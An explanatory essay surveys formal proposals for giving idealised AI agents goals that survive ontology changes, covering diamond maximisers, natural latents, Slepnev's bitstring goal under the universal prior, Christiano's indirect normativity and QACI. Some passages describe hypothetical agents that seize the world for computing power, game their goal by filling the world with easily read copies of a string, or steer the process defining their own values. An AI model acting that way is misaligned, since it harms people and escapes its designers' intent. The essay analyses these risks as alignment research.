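The agent still wants to stand at the right end, as most people would expect. De Blanc observes that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original location. This holds for the ends, but the new corridor's middle location returns to itself only 28% of the time. The ends are also the easiest locations to match, because the agent can see them. If its goal had been to stand in the second location from the left, the same φ would give the new second location a utility of 1 and the middle one 0.503. It is hard to say whether that is the right answer.

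De Blanc called the method ad hoc and noted that it is too slow for large models. He left open how to handle continuous models, time steps of different lengths, and changes to the agent's sensors or motors. The method also relies on the old and new models being similar, which he justified by saying that both describe the same reality.

He suggested that in practice a programmer could define a utility function on one concrete ontology and have it translated automatically into all the others before switching the agent on. Doing the translation first suits UDT, but the world programs on a UDT agent's list are mostly different universes, so the designer can't assume they resemble the model in which the goal was written. The method would still return whichever φ fits best, even for a universe that contains nothing like a paperclip.

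### Diamonds and unlimited computing power

More computing power would help with de Blanc's search but wouldn't supply a definition. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, isolated this point by asking for a formula for an agent that would make as much diamond as possible if run on an impossibly large computer. He chose diamond because it has a precise physical definition. *Ontology identification problem*, a page on the AI alignment website Arbital, measures the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms.

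Two things may be unknown: the physical substrate and the agent's representation of it. A carbon atom has a nucleus with six protons, and protons consist of quarks, but there may be something more fundamental than quarks that nobody has discovered. Even a designer who knows exactly what diamonds are may not know how to find them in the agent's model.

AIXI shows how bad the second problem can be, because there is no general rule for counting the diamonds represented in the programs it uses to predict its input. In an extreme example from Arbital, a program predicts well because it simulates a large universe where a superintelligent civilisation evolves and makes the predictions. To count diamonds, the utility function would have to decode that universe, find the superintelligence, and find the concept of a diamond in its thoughts.

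A designer could avoid this by allowing only hypotheses with a known format. The resulting agent, AIXI-atomic, would consider only universes made of classical atoms, plus any extra rules needed to match everything the programmers have observed. Each hypothesis lists the atoms, their types and their bonds, so a short function can count the diamonds. As a further simplification, the agent runs on a single indestructible computer and knows how simulated light hitting its webcam becomes sensory data.

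The agent then observes the results of quantum experiments. None of its hypotheses directly describes a quantum universe, so it adopts the simplest atomic universe that explains the data. That universe contains an enormous computer built of classical atoms, which simulates quantum physics and controls the agent's webcam. The agent tries to maximise diamond in the universe outside this imaginary computer. It ignores diamonds made of quarks, and it isn't clear what it would do.

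According to Arbital, assigning zero probability to universes made of quarks has the same effect on behaviour as giving every such universe the same utility. A UDT designer who listed only atomic universes would therefore have written a goal that concerns only atomic universes.

People would expect an agent that wants diamonds to discover nuclear physics and conclude that a carbon atom is "really" a six-proton nucleus and its electrons. Arbital calls this *utility rebinding* and reports that there was no candidate formula for it, even with unlimited computing power. Kosoy's conversion programs are at least a partial candidate, because a short program could turn a quantum history into a list of atoms. However, they would also count simulated diamonds.

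A realistic agent would face this problem before it discovered any new physics. It would model the world at several levels, reasoning about wings when it designs an aeroplane and about atoms when it does chemistry. It might find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it found anything more fundamental than quarks, and its goal would have to keep its meaning through that change too.

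Rebinding can also require a decision about values. An agent that learns about neutrons will notice that carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon-12 but has two extra neutrons. Whether carbon-14 should count as carbon in the agent's goal depends on what the designer wanted, and the designer may never have thought about it. Arbital compares this to asking how much people should care about chimpanzees, whose brains have some but not all of the parts of a human brain. The agent could ask its programmers, but then it needs to recognise a programmer. If programmers are defined as being made of carbon atoms, the agent again has to decide what counts as carbon.

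The forum post *Are pre-specified utility functions about the real world possible in principle?* considers other ways to supply a definition, using the goal of bringing someone coffee. Defining coffee in terms of atoms would be like recognising cats with a formula about pixels, and anyone who could write that formula would hardly need the AI. Telling the AI in English to bring coffee requires it to already have the goal of turning English sentences into formal goals and pursuing them, and that goal is harder to formalise than coffee. A person could pursue coffee single-mindedly, but would rely on an intuitive sense of what having coffee means. An AI might also acquire a goal about coffee or diamonds through training, without anyone writing a definition.

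One commenter on the post says that most of the difficulty of AI alignment is in getting to the point where a designer can give an AI formally specified preferences about the real world. The post makes an exception for goals about formal systems, such as winning at Go or finding a proof, which avoid this difficulty because the designer already has a definition of the goal.

### The pointers problem

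Arbital suggests that people go through something like an ontological crisis when they hear that reality is only atoms and wonder where that leaves love or free will. Their desires apply to the brain's representation of other people, and a description in terms of atoms doesn't trigger those desires.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth calls a general version of this difficulty the *pointers problem*. People's values concern hidden, or *latent*, variables in their own models of the world. Someone who wants a friend to be happy cares about the friend's happiness, not about an image on the retina or a configuration of particles. To give an AI this goal, a designer has to identify what the variable corresponds to in the AI's model. Sometimes it may correspond to nothing. A person may want the ghost in the attic to be at peace, but an accurate model of the house has no variable for the ghost.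 Paperclips are an easier case, but they are still a variable in the designer's model, and the designer has to identify what that variable corresponds to outside the model.

### When a concept is sure to translate

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) look for conditions under which such a connection must exist. They start from evidence that concepts usually translate. Babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must already have picked out most of the things the word could mean. Neural networks also seem to represent many human concepts. But two models can make exactly the same predictions with completely different internal variables, so this evidence doesn't guarantee that any particular concept will translate.

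Their theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who have different models of the same world. It assumes that they agree about how to divide some observable part of the world into two pieces, X1 and X2, and assign the same probabilities to everything that could happen there. Each agent explains the observations with a latent variable, Λ. This variable must account for everything that the two pieces have in common:

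P(X1, X2 | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) · P(X2 | Λ)

Wentworth and Lorell call this condition *mediation*. If someone rolls a die of unknown bias many times, the early rolls help predict the later ones, but only because they give information about the bias. Once the bias is known, the early rolls no longer help.

The other condition is *redundancy*, which requires that either piece alone is enough to determine Λ:

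H(Λ | X1) = H(Λ | X2) = 0

where H is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about Λ. A variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas in a sealed container is close to being one. Anyone can measure it accurately in a small part of the gas, and once it is known, the exact positions of the molecules in one part say almost nothing about the positions in a distant part.

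By the theorem, if Alice's variable is a natural latent, it is a function of any variable Bob uses to explain the same two pieces. Alice's variable can be read from X1 and also from X2, so it is information that the two pieces share. Bob's variable accounts for everything they share, so it must contain this information. The converse also holds. Bob could use the complete state of either X1 or X2 as his variable, since each satisfies mediation. Alice can be sure of a translation in both cases only if each piece alone determines her variable.

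Small violations of the conditions cause only small errors. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias accounts for everything the two batches share. The majority result is almost redundant, because knowing one batch leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. By the theorem, knowing the bias then leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's majority result, compared with 1 bit for a toss-up.

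### Whether a paperclip qualifies

Wentworth and Lorell's conditions for natural latents suggest a fairly hopeful answer for ordinary paperclips, although natural latents don't always exist and Wentworth and Lorell don't discuss paperclips. Let X1 be the contents of a closed drawer at noon and X2 its contents at one o'clock. The number of paperclips is redundant, since anyone could count the clips at either time. It isn't a natural latent, because the two states also share the position of every clip, the colour of the wood, and anything else that lasts an hour. But the argument about Alice and Bob requires only that Alice's variable be redundant and that Bob's mediate. So any model that fully explains what the drawer's states at noon and one o'clock have in common must contain enough information to work out the number of paperclips.

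The general concept of a paperclip may qualify too, at least for a single brand. You can learn the length of the clips, the thickness of the wire and how it bends from either half of a large box. Once you know this design, the small faults in one half barely help you predict the faults in the other. The design is therefore close to a natural latent of the box. A plastic clip or a straightened one is a borderline case like carbon-14, and you can't use the theorem to determine whether it counts.

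These cases matter more to a maximiser than to someone looking for a paperclip in a drawer. The error in the theorem is an average over the situations the agents expect. In Carol's example, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the roughly 6% of coins that are almost fair, for which either majority is about equally likely. A translation of "paperclip" could likewise be accurate for almost everything in today's world and fail for a few strange objects. An agent that could make those objects with fewer resources than real paperclips would have a reason to fill the world with them.

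The theorem also guarantees only that a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell note that agents who want to communicate must still work out which words refer to which natural latents. A designer faced with an AI's unfamiliar model of our universe must do a similar search, though the theorem is a reason to expect that a translation exists there too.

It gives a UDT designer less help with the rest of the list. Alice and Bob model the same observations, but a quantum universe and a Game of Life grid are different worlds, so their models have no drawer in common. If no translation works for a universe, the designer could give all of its histories the same utility, and the agent would then ignore that universe. That would be acceptable to someone who only wants paperclips in universes like ours. But if the translation failed for our own universe, the agent would ignore it too, and choose its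 actions here for their effects on universes where it can recognise paperclips.

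## Making a chosen bitstring more probable

If the goal is a mathematical object, the designer doesn't have to specify how to identify paperclips in unfamiliar physics. Vladimir Slepnev proposed such a goal in *A way of specifying utility functions for UDT*, a December 2011 LessWrong post that came up again in the 2012 exchange. The designer picks a string of bits that describes the shape of a paperclip, and the UDT agent tries to make this string as probable as possible under the universal prior.

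### From a string to a paved-over world

For any string x, let

P(x) = Σ_p 2^(−|p|)

where the sum runs over all programs p that print x and then stop, and |p| is the length of p in bits. No program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the weights of all programs together from exceeding 1. If A is the paperclip string, the agent's utility is P(A).

Some of the programs in the sum simulate whole universes, even though the formula doesn't mention physics or the agent. One of them might run the physics of our universe, read the contents of a certain place at a certain time, print them and stop. If those contents are A, the program adds its weight to P(A). An agent in our universe could put A there, so it has some control over P(A).

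Slepnev's designer types the string into a computer, starts the agent on it, and also connects the agent's output to the internet. Slepnev expected the agent to find our universe among the programs, notice itself running there, take control, and remake the world to look like a paperclip from as many points of view as possible.

An agent with this goal gains from each extra copy of A until it runs out of places to put them. Suppose a program of n bits simulates our universe, reads an address from the rest of its input, and prints whatever is at that address. If all addresses have the same length and the agent has put A at a fraction f of them, this program contributes f · 2^(−n) to P(A). A million copies therefore contribute a million times as much as one. Since P(A) can't exceed 1, the goal also avoids the infinite totals that counting paperclips can produce.

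### How a decision can change a constant

P(A) is a constant, since nothing in its definition varies with the agent's action. The proof-searching agent in Slepnev's earlier post, *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, also works with a fixed number, so telling an agent to increase P(A) is less odd than it may seem.

To apply this to the prior, let r be a program of 5 bits that runs the agent and prints A if the agent returns 1. Its weight is 1/32. Let c be the total weight of all other programs that print A, and assume for now that none of them depends on the agent. The agent then reasons as follows:

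1. If it returns 1, r prints A, so P(A) = c + 1/32.
2. If it returns 2, r prints something else, so P(A) = c.
3. Whatever c is, c + 1/32 is larger than c.
4. It therefore returns 1.

The agent returns 1, so P(A) has always been c + 1/32. This value still depends on the agent's choice, because r would have printed something different if the agent had chosen differently. A commenter on Slepnev's earlier post wrote that decision making is all about being unable to see a whole theory from its axioms.

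Vladimir Nesov calls this *ambient control*. The LessWrong wiki entry *Ambient decision theory* describes a variant of UDT built around it, in which an agent can control which mathematical structure a fixed definition defines. In his 2010 post *Notion of Preference in Ambient Control*, Nesov argues that the structure could be a real number or an infinite set, not just the output of a program, as long as some axioms define it. The agent can also work with an outcome given as a formula, such as c + 1/32, without knowing its explicit value. A universe with random physics causes no special difficulty, since only the step from the definition to what it defines has to be deterministic.

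The agent must be unable to work out P(A) before it decides. If it had proved that P(A) = c + 1/32 and that returning 2 implies P(A) = c, then returning 2 would imply a contradiction. The agent could then prove an arbitrarily high value for returning 2, just as it could if it had proved that it wouldn't return 2. Nesov concludes that the agent has to reason from the definitions of its action and the outcome, without knowing their actual values.

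### Balancing paperclips and staples

Slepnev points out that an agent can do more with the universal prior than make one string likely. For instance, the designer could ask for a healthy balance between paperclips and staples. If B is a string that describes a staple, the agent would minimise

|P(A) − P(B)|

Suppose that programs the agent can't affect give A a weight of 1/8 and B a weight of 1/16. One more program, with a weight of 1/32, prints whichever string the agent chooses.

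| Agent's choice | P(A) | P(B) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5/32 | 2/32 | 3/32 |
| B | 4/32 | 3/32 | 1/32 |

The agent should choose B. If the fixed weights were reversed, it should choose A, even though nothing in its own universe would be different. No utility function that adds up separate values for each universe can express this preference, because it would give a staple here the same value whatever the other universes contained. Slepnev therefore describes the agent as picking one of several possible universal priors, and notes that its behaviour doesn't always look like utility maximisation from inside the multiverse. Dai's general form allows such a goal because it takes the histories of all world programs at once.

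The example also shows why the agent should choose a whole policy. Suppose it runs in four programs, each of weight 1/32, and receives a different input in each. It can balance the two strings exactly by choosing A on one input and B on the other three, which gives each string a weight of 5/32. An agent that chose separately on each input could fail to coordinate with itself, as UDT1 can with the red and green buttons.

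In Nesov's terms, the agent has to discover its utility function. The designer only defines the number that the agent should minimise. From this definition and its own source code, the agent works out that choosing A leads to 3/32 and choosing B leads to 1/32.

A real agent would probably not balance the two. Let g be the amount by which the fixed weight of A exceeds that of B, and let w be the weight the agent controls. To balance them, the agent should give (w + g)/2 to B and the rest to A, which is possible only if w is at least g. Otherwise it should give everything to B. A paperclip and a staple are simple shapes, so the shortest programs that print A and B probably just draw them. If the shortest program for A is one bit shorter than the one for B, it has twice the weight, and an agent inside a simulated universe probably controls far too little weight to offset the difference. The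 agent would then make only staples, forever. Even an agent that controlled enough weight would have no reason to make many of either, since two tiny probabilities are as well balanced as two large ones.

### Can the goal be defined?

The designer can write the definition of P(A) in a few lines after choosing the string and the universal computer. The definition won't need revision if physicists find something more fundamental than quarks. In this respect, Slepnev's goal is much easier to write than a formula for diamonds.

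There are several universal priors, and Slepnev leaves the choice between them open. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) compares four. The basic one, M(x), is the probability that a universal computer running on random bits produces an output that begins with x, whether or not it ever stops. M is not quite a probability distribution, because some programs print x and then nothing more, so the probabilities of x followed by 0 and x followed by 1 can add up to less than the probability of x. The normalised version rescales the probabilities at each step to remove this shortfall. A third version counts only programs that go on printing forever, and a fourth divides the third by a constant so that its total is 1.

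| Version of the prior | What an ordinary program can do |
|---|---|
| M, which counts every program whose output begins with x | Approach the value from below |
| M, normalised bit by bit | Approach the value, but not always from the same side |
| Only programs that print forever | Nothing that always converges, at least for some universal computers |
| Only programs that print forever, normalised | The same |

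Endless output causes trouble when, for example, a program prints A and then runs an infinite series of searches, pausing its output until each one succeeds. Watching the program can't confirm that it will print forever, because another search always follows, or rule it out, because the current search may still succeed. Leike and Hutter build a universal computer that has many programs like this, and prove that no ordinary program can approximate the third version on that computer, even given unlimited time. A designer who wants the agent to be able to estimate its goal should therefore prefer one of the first two versions.

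### Can it be computed?

A program can produce better and better lower bounds on P(A) by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−|p|) whenever a program p prints A and stops. Suppose that after a trillion steps, programs with a total weight of 0.10 have printed A and programs with a total weight of 0.55 have printed something else. P(A) must then lie between 0.10 and 0.45. But some of the remaining programs will run forever, and no general method can identify them, so the upper and lower bounds may never meet.

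Leike and Hutter prove that M is not computable by supposing that it is and constructing a sequence M predicts badly:

1. At each step, calculate the probability M gives to the next bit being 1. If it is more than 1/2, make the next bit 0. Otherwise make it 1.
2. Every bit then had a probability of at most 1/2, so M gives the first t bits a probability of at most 2^(−t).
3. If M were computable, a program of some fixed length L could print the whole sequence by following step 1. M would then give every opening stretch a probability of at least 2^(−L).
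4. Once t exceeds L, these two limits contradict each other.

The proof rules out a general method for calculating M that a designer could apply to any string, though it may still be possible to calculate M for a particular string. For example, M is 1 for the empty string, because every output begins with it.

The balance goal is slightly harder to estimate. Leike and Hutter call a function *limit computable* if some program produces estimates that converge to the right value, even if nobody can tell when the estimates have become accurate. The difference of two limit computable functions is also limit computable, so a program can approach |P(A) − P(B)| by taking the absolute difference between its current lower bounds on P(A) and P(B). In the toy prior, if the program finds the 1/8 for A first, then the 1/16 for B, and then finds that the agent chooses B, its estimates will be 4/32, 2/32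 and 1/32. If it finds B's weight first, they will start at 2/32, stay there when it finds A's, and end at 1/32. With more programs in the prior, the estimates could rise and fall many times.

An agent can't make its decision by running this procedure to the end, even with unlimited time. One of the programs it would have to run is the program that contains the agent, which can't continue until the agent decides.

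### Can an agent reason about it?

Nesov's agent only proves things about the outcome, which can be much easier than simulating it. Someone who drops a coin into a sealed jar knows that the jar now contains more money, without knowing how much was in it before. Likewise, the agent that controls r can rank its two actions without computing c.

Whether this works depends on the goal. To maximise P(A), the agent needs to know only whether its action raises or lowers P(A). To balance A against B, it must also know which of the fixed weights is larger. The toy example gives these weights, but an agent facing the real prior would have only lower bounds on them, and programs that are still running could change which is larger.

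Even for the simpler goal, the assumption that c doesn't depend on the agent is false. Infinitely many programs contain or predict the agent, and some of them print A only if the agent returns 2. If one such program were 6 bits long, returning 1 would add 1/32 to P(A) and subtract 1/64, so the agent would still gain. But to be certain, it would have to prove that all the other programs together couldn't reverse this gain. With real physics, it would also have to prove what a simulation of an entire universe prints. A search for proofs is unlikely to make much progress on either task.

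The agent therefore needs probabilities for mathematical statements, and Dai didn't specify the subroutine that should supply them. Slepnev assumes that someone has already built it, and he ends his post with a warning to anyone who invents "a powerful math intuition device". The proposal replaces the problem of recognising paperclips with the problem of building such a device, which a UDT agent would need whatever its goal.

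An agent that settles for a nearly best action would need a carefully chosen margin. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017) shows that AIXI is not limit computable, because it is hard to determine whether two actions are exactly tied. An agent that accepts any action whose value is within a margin ε of the best avoids this problem and is limit computable. But if the programs that contain a bitstring maximiser are all at least 1,000 bits long and have very little total weight, nothing the maximiser does will change P(A) by as much as 0.01. With ε = 0.01, every action would be acceptable, including doing nothing. The designer would have to set the margin relative to the weight that the agent can affect, and nobody knows that weight either.

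### Reading the string out of a universe

The first objection in the comments on Slepnev's proposal was that a physical memory containing a string looks nothing like the string. A full description of the memory would be a quantum wave function of a great many particles. Another commenter replied that a relatively short program turns one into the other. A third strongly doubted this, suspecting that finding and interpreting the memory would often take more data than specifying both the universe and the string. As a test, this commenter suggested opening Golly, a program that runs the Game of Life, loading its ready-made computer pattern, letting it run for a while, and trying to extract the contents of the computer's memory with a hex editor. The reply was that the short program had been meant for a universe containing only the memory, which was not a useful case to consider here.

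The test measures how hard it is for a person to find the right reading program, but P(A) depends on the program's length, since the universal prior includes every program whether or not anyone has found it. A program that reads the Game of Life computer must specify where the memory is and which patterns stand for 0 and 1. This might take very few bits, even though a person would spend hours working it out.

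The doubt could still be justified for our own universe. The laws of physics may be short, whereas an address in space and time already takes a few hundred bits, and the program must also specify the format of the memory. But the proposal would work even then. If the universe takes 500 bits and the reading takes 1,500, putting A into the memory raises P(A) by 2^(−2,000). The agent cares about nothing else, so even this tiny increase determines its choice.

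A long reading program matters more when the agent can't tell which universe it is in. Suppose a much simpler universe also contains the agent, and takes only 100 bits to describe and 50 to read. That universe has 2^1,850 times the weight of ours. If the agent receives the same input in both, it will choose whatever output puts A in the right place in the simpler universe, even if that output achieves nothing in ours. To its designer in our universe, the agent might appear to behave at random.

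### Cheap output channels

The more serious problem for anyone who wants paperclips is that P(A) rewards copies of a string. Suppose A is a digital picture of a paperclip. A program could obtain A from a real paperclip by simulating our universe, placing an imaginary camera in front of the paperclip, calculating the light that reaches it, and saving the result in the right format. Another program could read A from a disk on which the agent has written it. If the camera program is 270 bits longer than the disk program, its weight is smaller by a factor of 2^270, or about 10^81.

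The camera also has to reproduce A exactly. A scratch on the wire or a slightly different angle would change some of the bits, and even one wrong pixel makes a different string. A disk can store the correct bits every time. The agent would therefore have a strong reason to cover the world with copies of the picture in whatever form is easiest to read, and hardly any reason to make real paperclips. Slepnev's prediction that the world would look like a paperclip from many points of view is right only if those include reading a disk.

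Kosoy's glider formula had a similar flaw, because a paperclip version of it would count simulated paperclips. A string goal is worse because an agent could satisfy it without even simulating a paperclip. The designer could try to exclude the disks by counting only programs that read A from the shape of an object, but would then have to define shapes and objects in unknown physics. Replacing A with the set of all strings that look like pictures of paperclips would make the goal more tolerant of scratches, but disks could store those strings too.

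A bitstring maximiser would also want to write A first in places with unusually short descriptions, such as the hottest point in a galaxy. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* discusses the related worry that agents inside simulated universes could manipulate the prior to influence whoever uses it.

Some reading programs might not read at a fixed time. One could run our universe until a certain marker appears and then print what follows it. This program would contribute the same amount to P(A) however late the agent wrote the marker, so it would give the agent no reason to hurry, as in the procrastination paradox. Programs that read at fixed times do give the agent a reason to start soon, because every delay means missing some of them.

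### Control over higher oracles

If an agent can control the universal prior, it also seems able to control far stranger things, such as Chaitin's constant, Ω, the probability that a random program halts. This alarmed at least one LessWrong user in December 2011. Suppose a 100-bit program q runs the agent, halts if the agent returns 1, and otherwise runs forever. By returning 1, the agent adds 2^(−100) to Ω.

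Ω can serve as a halting oracle, because anyone who knew its first n binary digits could determine which programs of up to n bits halt. They would run all programs in parallel until the total weight of those that had halted reached the number given by these digits. No other program of n bits or fewer could halt after that, because it would add at least 2^(−n) and make the total too large.

A computer with this oracle can't solve its own halting problem, which takes a stronger oracle. The *arithmetical hierarchy* classifies problems by how many levels of such oracles they require. Each level has its own version of Ω, and some of the programs that contribute to that Ω run the agent. The agent thus appears to control every level of the hierarchy, although it is an ordinary program that can't compute even the lowest-level Ω.

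A computer with an oracle doesn't have to use it, so it can run q like any other program. When the agent returns 1, q halts on every level and adds a little to each constant. A powerful oracle could predict what the agent will return, but the prediction would still depend on the agent's decision, as it does with a perfect predictor in counterfactual mugging.

The agent's control is also crude. Adding 2^(−100) to Ω always flips its hundredth binary digit, but the agent doesn't know what that digit would otherwise have been. It can therefore make Ω larger but can't choose to make the digit a 1. The balance goal had the same difficulty, since the right action depended on the unknown remainder of a sum. Nesov writes that in principle nothing is exempt from ambient control, because one can define anything axiomatically, but that some definitions are constant with respect to a given agent. For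 example, an agent can't change the trillionth digit of π, since nothing in the definition of π depends on what the agent does.

Dai's idea of using oracle machines, which would give weight to some uncomputable universes, would also work in the definition of P(A). The agent could still reason about the programs that contain it, but an ordinary computer might no longer be able to produce estimates that converge to P(A).

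### AIXI and human happiness

Slepnev thought that his agent would be as willing as AIXI to kill everyone, but that it probably wouldn't sabotage itself by mining its own processor for silicon or becoming solipsistic. AIXI might mine its own processor because it stands outside the world it predicts. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that AIXI is uncomputable but the environments it interacts with are computable. This means that none of its hypotheses can contain it. AIXI could learn that a certain box contains silicon without representing that its own thinking happens there. A UDT agent looks for the consequences of its decision in programs that include the agent, so it can work out that mining the processor would stop it from writing more copies of A. It would protect the processor only as long as this helped to raise P(A).

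Slepnev doesn't explain what he means by solipsistic, but he may be thinking of AIXI's incentive to take over its own inputs. A bitstring maximiser gains nothing from pleasant observations. It might still fill its camera's memory with A, because that memory is one more place where a program could read A.

Slepnev found his own idea scary because well-meaning people might be tempted to use it. They could work out which computational descriptions of the human brain correspond to happiness and ask an agent to make those bitstrings more probable. He thought a correct implementation could work and might even be preferable to an unfriendly AI, but would lose many other human values. He asked anyone who had the necessary mathematical device not to use it this way, and to first solve the problem of friendly AI, meaning AI that shares human values.

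The preference for output channels that are easy to read makes the plan look worse than Slepnev suggested. A program can read the description of a happy brain more easily from a disk than from a living person, so the agent could make that description enormously more probable without making anyone happy. To prevent this, the designers would have to reward running the computation, not just storing its description, and that requires a way to determine which computations a universe runs.

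## Pointing at a person or a procedure instead of a thing

A designer who can't define a paperclip in unfamiliar physics may know somebody who could learn to recognise one there. *Indirect specification* means defining the goal as whatever a chosen person or procedure would output, instead of describing the outcome itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this *indirect normativity*. An Effective Altruism Forum entry, *Indirect normativity*, gives the example of what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions.

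The person can decide cases the designer never considered, such as plastic paperclips or diamonds made of carbon-14. The agent needs a way to find that one person, or one record of them, in a universe whose physics the designer may not know. This looks easier than recognising every paperclip, since the agent only has to succeed once. But mistakes are more serious, because an agent that finds the wrong person may have a completely different goal from the intended one, while an agent that miscounts a few paperclips still has roughly the right goal.

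### Christiano's formal human

In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described what he believed was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He didn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. In a LessWrong post about it, he wrote that nobody would want to run an AI with these values, but that people could now state their objections fairly concretely.

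In outline, the definition has four steps:

1. Record in great detail what a person perceives and does. Call the record D.
2. Condition the universal prior ξ on D. In the simplest version, the person's response to a new input x is the most probable continuation, H(x) = argmax_y ξ(y | D, x).
3. Describe a hypothetical environment in which H can reflect for a very long time with the help of powerful computers.
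4. Let U be whatever H decides on in the end.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define but hard to compute exactly. The prime number theorem still gives this number to within about one part in 10^30. An AI would likewise have to draw conclusions about U without running centuries of reflection.

One LessWrong commenter thought it superficial to hand the problem to a group of simulated people on imaginary hardware when real people could try to solve it now. Another answered that the AI could start on weak hardware, because it only has to reason about what the process would probably output. People do this whenever they discuss whether the proposal would work, so an AI as intelligent as they are should be able to do it too, perhaps by watching them or asking them. But in practice, the AI might decide that it needs a better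 estimate of U and take over everything within reach to get more computing power.

Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, had already described a problem with step 2. A human brain has around 10^14 connections between neurons, so a program that listed them would need at least 10^14 bits. A program that simulates the laws of physics and reads D from the right place might need only a few thousand. The shortest description of the person would then be a description of the whole universe, which doesn't isolate anything about the person.

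This matters because the designer needs a function that gives the person's response to any input x, but has only a history of what actually happened. The universe program correctly predicts what the person did next in the laboratory. But if the person never received x there, D followed by x contradicts the program, and conditioning on that sequence rules the program out. H(x) then depends on programs that match D exactly but depart from real history afterward to produce x. Nothing ensures that these programs respond to x as the real person would.

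Step 4 raises a different problem for an updateless agent. The hypothetical process outputs a number, and the agent tries to make that number large, much as Nesov had wanted. If H predicts the agent while reflecting, H contains a copy of the agent, and the agent's decision can influence which definition of value H chooses. The agent would then have a reason to steer H towards a definition that is easy to maximise. A commenter proposed that the process should take no input and should not run the agent. This is sensible, but H might want to predict how the agent would act on a draft of the goal before approving it.

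The result also depends on how well the person reflects. One commenter pointed out that a village fool would fail, and asked how anyone could know that a reasonably intelligent person would not. Another critic argued that we can already list ways the reflection could go wrong, such as the person becoming twisted in an environment that looked ideal. If we can call the output a failure, it can't be what we mean by the person's values. But a thermometer can be useful without defining temperature, and the output of Christiano's proposal likewise only has to be good enough to act on.

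Christiano later changed the definition so that the judges are people living in the real world under the protection of their AI. A person today delegates to a slightly later person they trust, who delegates to a later one, and so on. He wanted the AI to need only predictions it would be good at anyway, and he worried that hypothetical people in strange surroundings might reach bad conclusions. But the chain of delegation may lead into futures to which the AI assigns very low probability and which it can't predict well. Christiano also doubted that the strong form of the idea could work. People at the end of the chain might notice an early mistake and not report it, since correcting it would mean they never existed.

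A designer could try to delegate more than the goal. In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano considers leaving decision theory to idealised judgement as well, and he isn't convinced this is impossible. One commenter on the 2012 proposal suggested asking the hypothetical person which universal distribution to use, so that a UDT designer wouldn't have to choose the weights. But the agent needs some weights to work out what the person would say, and step 2 already uses a universal prior to define the person.

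### Leake's question and answer

Tamsin Leake's *question-answer counterfactual interval*, or QACI, leaves out the model of the brain. *the QACI alignment plan table of contents* collects the posts on it, most of which come from Orthogonal, a research organisation that works on formal goals for AI. The proposal goes like this:

1. A user's computer stores a question q, which can be any distinctive file. Some time later it stores the user's answer r.
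2. In each candidate universe, the mathematics locates q and r.
3. It replaces q with a different question q′, keeps everything else the same, and lets the universe run on.
4. Whatever then appears in the place of r is the answer to q′.

The new question might ask for a utility function. An answer can also request another question, so short intervals add up to a long deliberation. If each interval lasts a day, a chain of 1,000 gives the user almost three years.

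This repairs the missing input in Christiano's construction, because the universe program now has a place where a new question can go. To find that place, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* introduces a "carver". Given a universe w that contains q, the carver returns a function e that extracts q, a piece of data c that represents everything else, and a function p that puts the two together:

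e(w) = q and p(q, c) = w

The universe with the new question is then p(q′, c). Suppose the state of a tiny universe is 10110010 and q is 1011. One carving keeps the last four bits, 0010, as c and puts any question in front of them. With q′ = 0001, the new state is 00010010. A second carving does the same for 1011 but returns eight zeros for any other question. Both reproduce the actual universe, but they give different results for every question other than 1011. A preference for short programs favours the first carving, since the second needs a special case.

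According to the sketch, a carving taken from one universe would return garbage in the vast majority of others. The hope is that the successful cases stand out from the noise. Suppose the successful carvings have 1% of the total weight and agree on one answer, while the failures spread the other 99% evenly over a billion answers. The right answer then has about ten million times the weight of any wrong one. But if failures often produce the same thing, such as an empty file, that file needs only 2% of the total weight to beat the right answer.

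The discussion under *Orthogonal's formal goal alignment theory of change* includes a claim that maximising diamond is harder than alignment, because a diamond goal has to refer to diamonds in any physics, whereas QACI only has to refer to data causally connected to a human. The claim is plausible as far as finding the data goes, because two random million-bit files have a 2^−1,000,000 chance of matching, and no paperclip has such an exact signature.

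Finding the right copy is harder. The computer may have made a backup of q, and the agent may have another copy in its memory. If the carver picks a backup that nobody reads, changing it doesn't change the user's answer, so every question gets the answer r. Leake's table of contents lists locating such data as a separate problem.

QACI gives the user power over the goal, whatever the user's values are. According to the same discussion, it would solve diamond maximisation if the people in the interval wanted diamonds. Leake and Persson's *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal* states the proposal mathematically, and they believed they had filled in most of the critical details. An early version left open whether to use infra-Bayesian physicalism for the counterfactuals.

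### Oesterheld's inferred goals

Leake preferred questions and answers to inferring the user's utility function because it's hard to predict which part of a mind the inference would pick out. In *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, Oesterheld (2018) attempts this inference for every physical object at once. Preference utilitarianism is the ethical view that the best outcome is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences. Economists usually formalise it by assuming a list of agents with known utility functions, but a physical universe has no such list.

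Oesterheld's universes are cellular automata, a class that includes the Game of Life. A *structure* s is any pattern of values on a finite set of cells. To find out what it wants, he uses Bayes' theorem:

P(u | s) = P(s | u) · P(u) / P(s)

Here P(u) is the prior plausibility of the utility function u, which is higher for simpler functions. P(s | u) is the probability that an approximately rational being would choose the structure s if it wanted to maximise u. This treats a structure's goal as the purpose someone might have chosen it for.

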